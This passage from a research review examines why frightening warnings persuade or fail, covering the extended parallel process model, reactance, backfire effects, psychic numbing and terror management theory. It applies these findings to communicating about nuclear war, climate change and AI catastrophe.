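Lucy Popova reviewed research on the model in *The Extended Parallel Process Model: Illuminating Gaps in Research* (2012) and found that researchers had left some of its propositions untested and measured its concepts inconsistently. They seldom measured fear itself, although the model treats fear as the cause of rejection. The condition in which the model predicts the most harm is one of the least studied, because few researchers had tried to lower people's sense of efficacy. Many consider it unethical to frighten people and then persuade them that nothing will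 help.

The critical point makes the model hard to refute because Witte expects its position to vary with the topic, the population and the individual. A defender can explain a strong warning's success by saying that the audience had not reached the critical point, or its failure by saying that the audience had reached it. Avoidance is also hard to measure directly because, as Witte acknowledges, people who are defensively avoiding a threat don't know they are doing it.

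Maloney, Lapinski and Witte herself had reviewed the evidence a year before Popova did. Their paper, *Fear appeals and persuasion*, used general criteria for judging communication theories to compare the data with the model's predictions, and described how researchers had adjusted and extended the model. The discriminating value partly answers the charge that the model can explain anything, because researchers using it must make a prediction for each person before looking at the outcome.

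Experiments that vary threat and efficacy independently are a better test because they can show that the predicted interaction between the two is absent. The six studies that Peters and colleagues pooled clearly showed the interaction. But in 2007, de Hoog and colleagues tested whether information about response efficacy strengthened the effect of severity or vulnerability on intentions and behaviour. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant.

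## The view that pressure provokes resistance

In Witte's model, people reject a frightening warning when they see no workable remedy. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people reject a message when they feel pressured by it, and this can happen even if the remedy is cheap, easy and certain to work.

### Freedom, threat, reactance and restoration

The handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides reactance theory into four parts: a freedom, a threat to it, reactance, and restoration of the freedom.

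A freedom is anything people know they may do and feel able to do. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that it can be an attitude or an emotion as well as an action. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* also counts the freedom not to commit to any position, so someone with no opinion on nuclear weapons may resent a demand to take a side.

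A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. A ban removes a freedom, but advice, nagging and even a favour that calls for repayment can threaten one. People react more strongly when the freedom matters more to them and when they can see that the speaker means to persuade them. Some requests are therefore more likely than others to provoke resistance, however politely a campaign words them. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of climate appeals in Switzerland, cites figures showing that 81% of residents were willing to pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 40% to give up their car.

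Reactance is the resulting urge to get the freedom back. People can restore it directly by doing what the message forbids or refusing what it recommends, which can produce a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, leaving them too young to drink legally. People can also restore the freedom indirectly. A student who can't get a drink may watch friends drink, come to like alcohol more, insult whoever made the rule, or deny that drinking is a problem.

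People who try and fail to regain a freedom may eventually give up, which Rosenberg and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. This would look like fatalism to an observer, but it would result from failed resistance to pressure rather than from the size of the danger.

### Pressure and fear

Reactance theory predicts resistance when people are told what to do, even if the message doesn't frighten them. An office memo ordering staff to use a new form, for example, may annoy them enough that they ignore it. The theory gives no particular reason to expect resistance to a film of a burning city that terrifies its audience without telling them what to do.

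Reactance is easy to confuse with fear control, because in both cases people may deny the danger or become hostile to the speaker. People in fear control need a remedy they can believe in, but people who feel pushed may already believe in the remedy, and insisting on it more could strengthen their resistance. Campaigners can't tell which problem to fix from a survey that records only denial.

Pressure and fear are harder to separate in experiments than in the theory. *An explication of the reactance processing model* describes an experiment in which 550 college students read messages about exercise and sunscreen. The messages varied in how much they threatened the reader's choice, how vivid they were, and how explicit their advice was. Threats to choice and vivid language both raised reactance, but explicit advice did not. Reynolds-Tylus also cites a study in which fear appeals increased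 reactance.

Vivid warnings may do the most harm when they also give orders. In two experiments by Xu, on drunk driving and smoking, viewers judged dramatic advertisements most effective when the language was not controlling. Dramatic advertisements with controlling language made them angriest. This suggests that campaigners with frightening facts to report should make their instructions less controlling before they tone down the facts.

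A sense of danger might reduce reactance. Rosenberg and Siegel found that controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, a controlling message provoked no more reactance than a supportive one. But the researchers studied uncertainty, and a frightening warning may leave people certain that something terrible is coming.

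### How researchers measure reactance

Jack Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. In a 1981 restatement of the theory, he and Sharon Brehm treated reactance as a hypothetical state that researchers infer from its effects. This made the theory too easy to confirm, since researchers could attribute any message's failure to reactance. Reynolds-Tylus notes that doing so became common.

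In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested a direct measure of reactance in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Some participants read a message that put heavy pressure on them, and others read a gentler one. All participants rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, and wrote down their thoughts while reading it. Coders split these responses into separate thoughts, removed statements of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained.

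Dillard and Shen then compared four accounts of what reactance consists of:

- counter-arguing alone
- anger alone
- anger and counter-arguing, each with its own effect on persuasion
- anger and counter-arguing as parts of a single state, with effects that researchers cannot separate

The last account, which they called the intertwined model, fitted the data best on both topics. Rains and Turner later added a fifth model, in which people first become angry and then argue, but the intertwined model again fitted best. In 2013 Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants. *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions* reports that Rains compared five models on these data and that the intertwined model fitted best.

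However, the measure is not specific to pressure. Kim, Levine and Allen found that personal insults and poor arguments produce the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports a replication on a topic where boomerangs could occur. Someone who only thinks a warning is badly argued could therefore score high on reactance.

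Brian Quick and colleagues recommend first asking people whether they felt their freedom was threatened, for example whether the message "tried to make a decision for me". If they felt no such threat, their anger probably has another cause. This is especially useful for warnings of catastrophe, which people may dispute simply because they find the evidence weak.

### Controlling language and the restoration of choice

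In a typical experiment, some people read a message with phrases such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny", and others read the same advice with "perhaps" or "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Relationship | Correlation | Number of results |
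|---|---|---|
| Controlling language and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Controlling language and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a d of about 0.43. Controlling language therefore has a moderate effect on anger, and angrier people are somewhat less persuaded.

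Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same sequence, from controlling language to a sense of threatened freedom, then to reactance and weaker persuasion. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the last link was consistent but weak, and results varied widely between studies. Messages with more kinds of forceful wording did not provoke stronger reactions. The analysis covered written messages about personal health and excluded requests to help others, such as organ donation, so its results may not apply to warnings that ask people to protect a whole society.

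Some experiments vary other features of the message along with the pressure. In one, adolescents who saw an advertisement saying "It's your health, your body, your brain" reported weaker intentions to use cannabis than those who saw "Only complete idiots would do drugs". The second advertisement is also insulting, and Kim, Levine and Allen's results suggest that an insult could provoke the same reaction without any pressure.

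People also differ in how readily they feel pressured. When researchers described COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory instead of voluntary, only people with a general tendency toward reactance reacted more strongly.

Offering alternatives can reduce reactance. Shen found that students felt less threat to their freedom when a skin cancer message offered two options, such as sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it offered one. In another study, Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues listed five ways to save energy or water. Readers who could choose the ones that suited them showed less reactance than readers told to do all five.

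A message can also end with a line that restores the reader's sense of choice, which researchers call a restoration postscript. Miller and colleagues gave college students a message about physical activity that ended either with "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself" or with a neutral line about the next step in the study. Students who read the first ending felt less threat to their freedom.

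Later results were mixed. Bessarabova and colleagues found that such a postscript helped after a high-pressure message about recycling but had no effect after a low-pressure one. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that it can backfire after gentle language, perhaps because it reminds people of pressure they had not noticed. Quick and colleagues found no benefit in radio advertisements about organ donation, but their postscript had fewer than 10 words, while earlier ones had more than 50.

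### One warning in two forms

Here is an invented warning about nuclear war in a high-pressure form:

> A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and smoke from the burning cities could ruin harvests around the world. You must stop ignoring this. You have to write to your senator today and demand an arms control treaty. There is no other choice.

A low-pressure form might keep the same first sentence:

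> A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world. An arms control treaty could make such a war less likely. If you would like to help, you could write to your senator or join a local group that supports a treaty.

The danger is equally severe in both versions. The second replaces the orders with suggestions and offers two ways to help. It also describes what the treaty would achieve. In a strict experiment, the first version would need this description too, because readers might otherwise prefer the second for its remedy. The second version has no postscript because Bessarabova and colleagues found no benefit from one after a low-pressure message.

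Gentle wording may leave people unaware that the speaker considers the matter urgent or wants them to act. It also can't remove pressure that comes from the policy itself. A driver who hears a polite case for banning petrol cars may still object to losing the car.

### How common boomerang effects are

Byrne and Hart (2009), in *The Boomerang Effect*, reviewed cases in which messages had the opposite of their intended effect and proposed two ways this happens. People may absorb a harmful part of the message instead of the intended part, or they may understand the message as intended and resist it. Reactance is an example of the second. A suicide prevention message that makes suicide seem normal would backfire in the first way, without anyone feeling pressured.

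Their cases include D.A.R.E., a drug education programme in American schools. It had a true boomerang effect among suburban children, as those who took part later used more drugs than those in the control group.

Byrne and Hart also accept comparisons between two messages as evidence of a boomerang, which makes boomerangs look more common. They cite an experiment in which some students, especially men who often drank, drank more after a message telling them to abstain than similar students did after a message recommending moderation. As with the Greenwich pupils, this shows only that one message worked worse than another. Their review also can't show how often campaigns produce boomerangs, because they set out to collect cases of them.

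To test for a boomerang effect, Hart and Nisbet (2012) recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural upstate New York. Two-thirds read a news story saying that climate change could expose farmers and other outdoor workers to diseases such as West Nile virus, while a comparison group read nothing. Depending on the version of the story, the farmers lived in upstate New York or far away, in Georgia or France. All the participants then rated their support for government action, including regulations and taxes on industries with high emissions.

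Neither story changed support for climate policy on average. But among people who read about the distant farmers, Democrats supported it more, and Republicans less, than members of their own party who had read nothing. The story about local farmers had little effect on Republicans.

The Republican result is a boomerang, but it may have nothing to do with pressure. Hart and Nisbet wrote the story as non-political news and did not measure anger. They proposed that the boomerang arose because Republicans identified less with the distant victims. The evidence is also thin, with about 80 people in each group. The "strongly partisan" Republicans in the analysis represent a point one standard deviation above the average on a party scale, which falls between "lean Republican" and "Republican" because the sample leaned Democratic. Hart and Nisbet advise caution in generalising from a single study.

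In March 2014 Jack Zhou, then at Duke University, tested eight persuasive passages about climate change on 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Zhou (2016) reports that the passages made people more resistant to climate action, regardless of their content or source. But with eight passages and a control condition, each group had only about 53 people, too few to compare the passages reliably with one another.

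### The rise and revision of the "backfire effect"

The idea that facts make opponents hold their views more firmly is familiar to many people from research on political misinformation. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested corrections in mock news articles. Undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read articles containing a politician's dubious claim on a subject such as the Iraq war or stem cell research. Some of the articles also contained a passage debunking the claim.

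The most famous result concerned Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the newspaper account that Nyhan reproduces in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, 34% of conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion. Among those who also read the refutation, 64% thought Iraq had possessed them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

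The backfire effect appeared in only two of the five experiments. Even so, journalists and other researchers often took it as proof that corrections are generally counterproductive, or as the reason false beliefs last.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) describes an early version of their work, in which 8,100 people saw corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording removed the effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), the final paper, covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. Wood and Porter chose issues polarising enough to make backfire likely, but no correction reliably produced it.

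Nyhan has since accepted this, calling backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). He also reports a further test with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever presidential candidate they supported.

Nyhan argues that false beliefs persist mainly because corrections fade, fail to reach the people who need them, and compete with politicians who keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 acceptance had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

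People can also accept a fact without changing their politics. Nyhan describes people who update their beliefs but then assign blame in a way that suits their party, or who say they distrust the information.

Unlike warnings, corrections usually state a fact without telling people to do anything. Wood and Porter's results are therefore strong evidence that unwelcome facts seldom push beliefs in the opposite direction, but they provide little evidence about how people respond to orders. Belief boomerangs can still occur. Zhao and Fink's *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, a study of 458 participants, found one when a message contradicted what people already thought.

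### Why reactance seldom reverses opinion

The correlations from *Message effects on psychological reactance* help explain how reactance can be common while boomerangs are rare. Multiplying the effect of controlling language on anger (0.21) by the link between anger and persuasion (−0.23) gives about −0.05, or a d of about −0.1. Adding negative thoughts as a separate route brings d to about −0.16. By comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.29 from fear appeals. On these figures, pressure would typically weaken a warning's effect without reversing it.

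This estimate is rough because it depends on anger reducing persuasion, and some people may be angry because they disliked the advice from the start. It also combines experiments on different topics and does not show how an especially resistant minority responds. Still, it fits the main pattern in the evidence. Researchers can reliably provoke and measure reactance, but an audience's average opinion seldom moves away from the position a message argues for.

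Reactance also occurs outside the laboratory. *Persuasive messages, social norms, and reactance*, by Dillard, Tian and colleagues, reports a survey of 681 people during a university's campaign for wearing masks against COVID-19, which found that the campaign provoked some reactance. Students there would have seen the message repeatedly, whereas most experiments present it once. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that repetition can create a "reactive spiral", in which people still angry about one threat to their freedom become more sensitive to the next. If they are right, single-message experiments underestimate the reactance provoked by a long campaign that keeps telling people what they must do.

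## The view that threats of mass death cause denial and numbness

The theories described so far treat tooth decay and nuclear war as dangers of the same kind that differ in severity. Some psychiatrists and psychologists disagree, believing that people shut out a danger that could kill millions or end a civilisation because they cannot take in so much death. If they are right, describing the disaster more fully may make people feel less, even when the warning offers a remedy and puts no pressure on anyone.

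The idea comes from interviews with Hiroshima survivors. Psychologists later tested related ideas in experiments on how people value large numbers of lives and how they react to reminders of their own death.

### Lifton's psychic numbing

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the 1945 atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In *Twins of the Apocalypse*, an excerpt published by Scientific American, he recalls that the most persistent rumour after the bomb fell was that trees, grass and flowers would never grow in the city again.

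*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports that survivors said they had very quickly "ceased to feel". Lifton called this psychic numbing, a loss of sensitivity to threats and experiences that would otherwise overwhelm a person. It can be useful, since rescue workers who felt the full horror of every death might be unable to carry on.

Lifton also applied the term to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, he says that from Hiroshima onwards many people felt the bomb could end the world. The hydrogen bomb then made this literally possible. People took this in, he says, but suppressed it with "a considerable amount of psychic numbing".

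A numb person in this sense knows about the danger but has no emotional response to it. Numbness of this kind is hard to establish in the general public. The survivors could describe how their feelings had stopped, but someone who rarely thinks about nuclear war may consider it unlikely or trust deterrence to prevent it. Interviews with survivors can't show whether numbness or one of these beliefs explains why other people rarely think about it.

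### Slovic's numbing by numbers

Paul Slovic, whose research on dreaded and unfamiliar hazards Witte used, offers a different explanation in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), a paper on why people ignore genocide. Slovic argues that people need to feel something before they act, and that large numbers produce little feeling even in people who have not been shocked or traumatized. Similarly, perceived brightness grows more slowly than the light itself, so a lamp four times as intense may look only twice as bright.

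Psychologists often describe this with a power function:

> perceived size of the loss = k × (number of deaths)^β

Here k is a constant that sets the scale. If β is 1, ten times as many deaths seem ten times as bad. A study of how people judged the death tolls of wars estimated β at 0.32, which makes ten times as many deaths seem only about twice as bad. But β rose to 0.99 when the researchers expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, so the numbing depended heavily on how they presented the numbers.

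In one experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 162 students whether to send a water-purification plane to various camps of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of the camps. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. These figures exclude students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in the smaller camps.

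Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated this experiment and an earlier one from the same paper, with 4,799 people in all. The plane experiment replicated twice. The earlier experiment, in which students compared aid to refugees with unrelated programmes such as road repairs, gave the opposite result in all three attempts, where people preferred to save lives in the larger camp.

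Even where the effect is real, it doesn't clearly apply to human extinction. The students seem to have valued the share of lives saved more than the number. A measure that prevented extinction would save everyone, so people who think in proportions should find it especially valuable.

Slovic also makes the stronger claim that compassion may be greatest for a single victim and start to shrink with the second. In a study by Kogut and Ritov, people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, including Slovic, showed 1,177 Americans either one or eight children from Darfur. But here, those who saw eight felt more compassion and a greater drop in mood. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they said they would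 donate.

All these experiments concern strangers who need help. A warning of nuclear war also threatens the listener, so indifference to distant victims is at best indirect evidence of how people react to such a warning. Slovic proposes creating laws and institutions that compel governments to respond to genocide, instead of relying on feeling.

### Terror management theory

Terror management theory starts from the fact that people know they will die. It proposes that they keep this knowledge from overwhelming them by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation or a set of values, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. Psychologists in this field call the belief a worldview and the feeling self-esteem.

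According to the theory, mortality salience (a reminder of one's own death) sets off two kinds of defence. People use immediate defences while they are consciously thinking about death. They may push the thought away, tell themselves that death is a long way off, or resolve to take better care of their health. Delayed defences come later, when people have stopped thinking about death but the idea still comes easily to mind. These defences have no logical connection with the danger. People hold on more tightly to their worldview, look for ways to feel worthy by its standards, and think less of those who criticise it.

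This theory predicts that a warning of mass death will strengthen whatever the audience already believes. A nationalist who sees a film about nuclear war might become more hostile to the rival country and less willing to sign a treaty with it, while a pacifist might become more committed to disarmament. Unlike reactance, this could happen even when the film makes no demands on anyone. Some people who discuss AI risk use the theory to argue against telling the public about the risk of extinction.

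### The Many Labs 4 replication

The first study in a 1994 paper by Greenberg, Pyszczynski and three colleagues is a typical experiment. Participants in the United States imagined either their own death or watching television. They then read one essay that praised the country and one that criticised it, and rated the writers. Those who had imagined their death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the others did.

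Published experiments had typically reported large effects of this kind. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated the 1994 study at 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. To find out whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, they had about half the laboratories follow a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, while the rest designed their own from the published description.

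Neither group of laboratories found the effect. The estimate across all of them was 0.07 (interval −0.03 to 0.17), on a scale almost identical to d. With an effect of that size, the average person who had imagined death would prefer the pro-American writer more strongly than about 53 of every 100 people who had imagined watching television. The result rules out a large effect in these conditions, but not a very small one.

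Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who support the theory, objected in 2020 that the team's analysis had departed from its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at every laboratory. When they counted only laboratories that met this standard, they found a statistically significant effect. The original researchers had also expected the effect mainly in white, American-born participants, and perhaps only in those who identified strongly with the country.

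Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under both sides' rules and under their own. Their method estimates the effect at each laboratory and the overall effect at the same time.

| Whose rules, and which participants | People | Laboratories | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, main analysis | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
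| Chatard and colleagues, all participants | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) |
| Chatard and colleagues, white and American-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) |
| Chatard and colleagues, strong American identity | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, all participants | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

The estimates rise as the theory predicts under Chatard and colleagues' rules for whom to include, but those rules discard up to 90% of the data, and every interval includes zero. Hoogeveen and colleagues instead analysed participants who identified strongly as American from all the laboratories that had recorded identity, and found an effect of 0.05. They also tried 45 combinations of inclusion rules, of which 43 produced evidence against an effect and two produced only weak evidence for one.

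The timing may also have mattered, because feelings about America may have been unusual around the election of Donald Trump. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, in an article announcing the results, report that one of the original researchers would not have run the study between September 2016 and May 2017. But *Defending one's worldview under mortality salience* (2021) also found no significant effect, and the pooled effect across its own studies was 0.09.

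The evidence is better for one part of the theory. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and found that imagining one's death brings death-related thoughts to mind. However, the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. The usual account of the two defences predicts the opposite, because it assumes that people suppress these thoughts at first and that they return later.

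### Threats of death compared with other threats

The terror management health model applies the theory to decisions about health. Goldenberg (2022) says in *Can death be good for your health* that she and Jamie Arndt developed it in 2008. The model predicts that once people stop consciously thinking about death, they do whatever supports their self-esteem, even if the warning recommends the opposite. Someone who takes pride in driving fast might respond to a warning about fatal crashes by driving faster.

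Witte's extended parallel process model treats death like any other harm. In *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Hunt and Shehryar (2022) compared the two models in an experiment where some messages threatened arrest or serious injury and others threatened death.

When perceived fear was the same across participants, Witte's model predicted how people responded to threats of arrest or injury. For threats of death, ego involvement (how far a person's sense of self depends on the behaviour in question) was a better predictor than danger control and fear control. Because fear was equal, the difference can't be just that death is more frightening than arrest.

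This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that messages about death and habits that boost self-esteem came close to backfiring. But that result was uncertain, and Hunt and Shehryar's comes from a single experiment. If they are right, campaigners should worry less about how intense a warning is overall and more about people whose pride depends on what the warning criticises, such as engineers who design nuclear missiles.

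### What the claim rests on

Lifton based his account of numbness after a catastrophe on clinical observation, and the survivors' testimony is good evidence for it. When he extends the account to people who have only heard about a danger, he relies on his own interpretation. Slovic's version has experimental support, but the results are mixed and depend on how researchers present the choice. Terror management theory once had the most impressive experimental record, but its central prediction, that reminders of death strengthen people's worldviews, has failed the largest tests.

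None of these experiments warned people of a disaster that would kill them and everyone they know. The terror management studies were about ordinary individual death, which a person's country or religion would survive. Human extinction would destroy those too, and the theory gives no clear reason to expect people to find comfort in a nation that would end when they do. The claim that people handle such dangers differently is therefore plausible but largely untested.

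### How to recognise each reaction in a survey

Writers on mass death often use "denial" for any failure to respond. Denial, avoidance, numbness and fatalism would produce different answers to a survey about, for example, nuclear war:

| Reaction | Is the danger real and serious? | Does it trouble you? | Do you follow news about it? | Could anything reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | No | Varies | Varies |
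| Avoidance | Often yes | Often yes, if pressed | No | Varies |
| Numbness | Yes | No | Varies | Varies |
| Fatalism | Yes | Varies | Varies | No |

A single survey can't prove that a warning caused any of these responses. People who call the danger small may have weighed the evidence and found it weak. To detect denial, researchers would need to warn a random half of the sample and see whether that half rated the danger as less serious than the other half did.

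Avoidance is easier to see in people's behavior than in what they say. Researchers could offer every respondent more information at the end of the survey and count how many take it.

To detect numbness, researchers have to ask about belief and feeling separately, because numb people would believe a warning but their mood would hardly change. Hagman and colleagues asked people to rate their mood from −10 to 10 before and after they saw the children. Low salience, meaning that an issue ranks below a person's other concerns, can look like numbness, but someone with more urgent problems may still be upset when an interviewer raises the subject. This similarity makes polls on nuclear fear in the 1980s easy to misread.

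Measuring fatalism about nuclear war requires asking people at least two questions, one about what they can do themselves and one about what can be done collectively. Someone who says "there is nothing I can do" may still believe that governments could prevent a war with a treaty. A person is a fatalist only if they also believe that neither a treaty nor any other collective remedy would work.

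## Whether a danger no individual can avert leaves room for a remedy

Most research on fear appeals has tested warnings that come with a remedy one person can carry out, such as a tetanus injection or a cancer test. No individual can take a comparable step against nuclear war, climate change or dangerous AI. A citizen can write to a legislator, join a campaign or support a treaty, but these work only if many other people do the same. If frightening warnings need a believable remedy, warnings about such dangers might fail however well written they are.

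Antinuclear campaigners faced this problem in the 1980s. The physician Helen Caldicott gave talks, which activists called "bombing runs", describing what a nuclear warhead would do to the audience's town. In *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti quote the director of Caldicott's organisation, who knew the talk's time had passed when someone interrupted it to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

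### The argument from missing remedies

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. A frightening warning leads people to act only if they believe that the recommended action would reduce the danger and that they can carry it out.
2. Nothing one ordinary person does noticeably changes the risk of nuclear war, climate change or an AI catastrophe.
3. Most people know this.
4. People who are frightened and see no remedy protect themselves from the fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

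If all four are true, a more convincing warning of catastrophe will produce more denial and avoidance.

The first and last premises come from Witte's extended parallel process model. Fuld and Nevin (1988) defended the third in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*. They thought that people generally do not act because they feel that individual action does not matter, and that teaching them about the nuclear threat would achieve little unless it also gave them a sense of personal efficacy.

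Surveys from the period partly support this. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies. In them, 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most had never signed a petition, written a letter or given money to the cause. Fiske found no evidence that they expected such actions to have any effect. However, most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, so helplessness may not be the main reason for their inaction.

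Fiske also gives grounds for doubting the fourth premise. She compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying and believes she can't change the odds. If asked, the friend says she is afraid, but she seldom thinks about it and gets on with her life. Some people would call this denial and others good sense. Fiske argues that staying fairly calm and doing nothing is not irrational if activism would make no difference. A warning without a remedy would then be wasted on such people, but it wouldn't drive them into denial.

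The first premise is probably too strong, because fear appeals without an efficacy statement still worked in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, though mostly for dangers with a familiar personal remedy.

### Collective efficacy

Critics of the argument accept that one person can do little but reply that collective efficacy, people's belief in what a group can do, can take the place of self-efficacy. *We need climate change mitigation*, a review of research on group identity and climate action, puts it as "Where I cannot do anything, WE might stand a chance". On this view, people who identify with a group see their own letter or vote as part of what the group does.

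*Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024) summarises three conditions that the psychologist Albert Bandura named for people to unite in this way. It must be clear that the action works, that individuals can take it, and that most of them are willing and likely to do so. Almost anyone can sign a petition, so political campaigns seldom need to tell people that they can act. People are more likely to doubt that governments will listen or that enough others will join.

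Collective efficacy doesn't fully answer the second premise, because someone can believe that a movement will succeed and also that it will succeed without them. Suppose that a million letters would reduce the chance of a war that kills 300 million people by one percentage point, and that each letter contributes equally. One letter then lowers the writer's own chance of dying by at most one in 100 million, which hardly justifies ten minutes' work. But the million letters save an expected three million lives, or three per letter, which gives people who care about strangers a strong reason to write. A warning that stresses the reader's own danger may therefore work less well for recruiting campaigners than for selling smoke alarms.

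Supporting a policy is easier than campaigning for it. Someone who tells a pollster they favour an arms treaty gives up nothing, and needs to believe only that the treaty would help, not that their own opinion will bring it about. This may be why support for the freeze was so high among people who felt politically powerless. Belief that regulation would be effective also mattered in an experiment on AI warnings. The argument from missing remedies is therefore weaker for policy support than for action. But people may also oppose a policy, such as a fuel tax, because of what it would cost them.

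### Tests on nuclear war

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) tested whether protection motivation theory, one of the sources of Witte's model, could predict who intended to act against nuclear war. Fiske reports that people's intentions were well predicted by the combination of thinking a nuclear war would be severe and thinking it likely, and that activists were also motivated by the combination of feeling politically capable and believing that political action works. The theory's four beliefs thus applied to a political problem as well as to personal health, with political action as the remedy.

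The results don't show that a warning can create these beliefs. People who already intend to protest have a reason to believe that protest works, so the intention could come before the belief.

A 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw, which Fiske also describes, shows that people who believe in different remedies take different kinds of action. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that no one could survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that people could survive a war but not prevent it. Both groups considered war relatively likely, but the activists worried about it more than the general public did, while the survivalists did not report being worried. Both groups believed in some remedy, but only the activists' remedy could make war less likely.

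An experiment in the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* compared efficacy-building messages, frightening messages and plain information about arms control. Men were less likely to act after the frightening message than after either of the others, while women were more likely to act after it. This difference could be due to chance, as it comes from a single experiment, though Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that women responded more to fear appeals than men did.

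### Tests on climate change

In 2010 the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Russell Spears and Colin Wayne Leach reported experimental evidence for a model with two routes to climate action, one through fear and the other through belief in the group's efficacy. If the routes are separate, a frightening warning can move people to act even if they doubt that the group will succeed, and evidence of its success would move them further. In Witte's model, those doubts would lead frightened people to reject the message.

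Frantz and colleagues examined a similar question in seven online experiments with 3,761 American adults. Perceived threat and personal efficacy both predicted intentions to act on climate change. Together with political views and other characteristics, they explained 45.6% of the variation in those intentions. Allowing the effect of threat to depend on efficacy raised this to only 46.0%. Low efficacy therefore did not remove the link between threat and intentions, contrary to what the first premise implies.

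In the same data, however, adding people's ratings of collective threat and efficacy to the personal ones increased the explained variation only from 46.2% to 46.8%. Among people who denied human-caused climate change, collective efficacy did not predict intentions. Frantz and colleagues suggest that Americans may be too individualistic to think in terms of "we".

Their questions may also be partly responsible. The questions covered how easy and how effective it would be for "people in general" to address climate change through their actions, but not whether most people are likely to act, which is Bandura's condition. Some of the intended actions were also personal, such as flying less, and personal efficacy naturally predicts those better.

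None of the seven experiments specifically tried to raise collective efficacy, and when the team pooled them, the messages had no effect on intentions. One experiment tested something close to a message about collective success. In it, 272 people read either a travel blog about two Indian cities or an article about how quickly the air there cleared during the COVID-19 lockdown. Those who read about the cleaner air had a stronger sense of efficacy and stronger intentions to act. The team did not repeat this experiment in the series.

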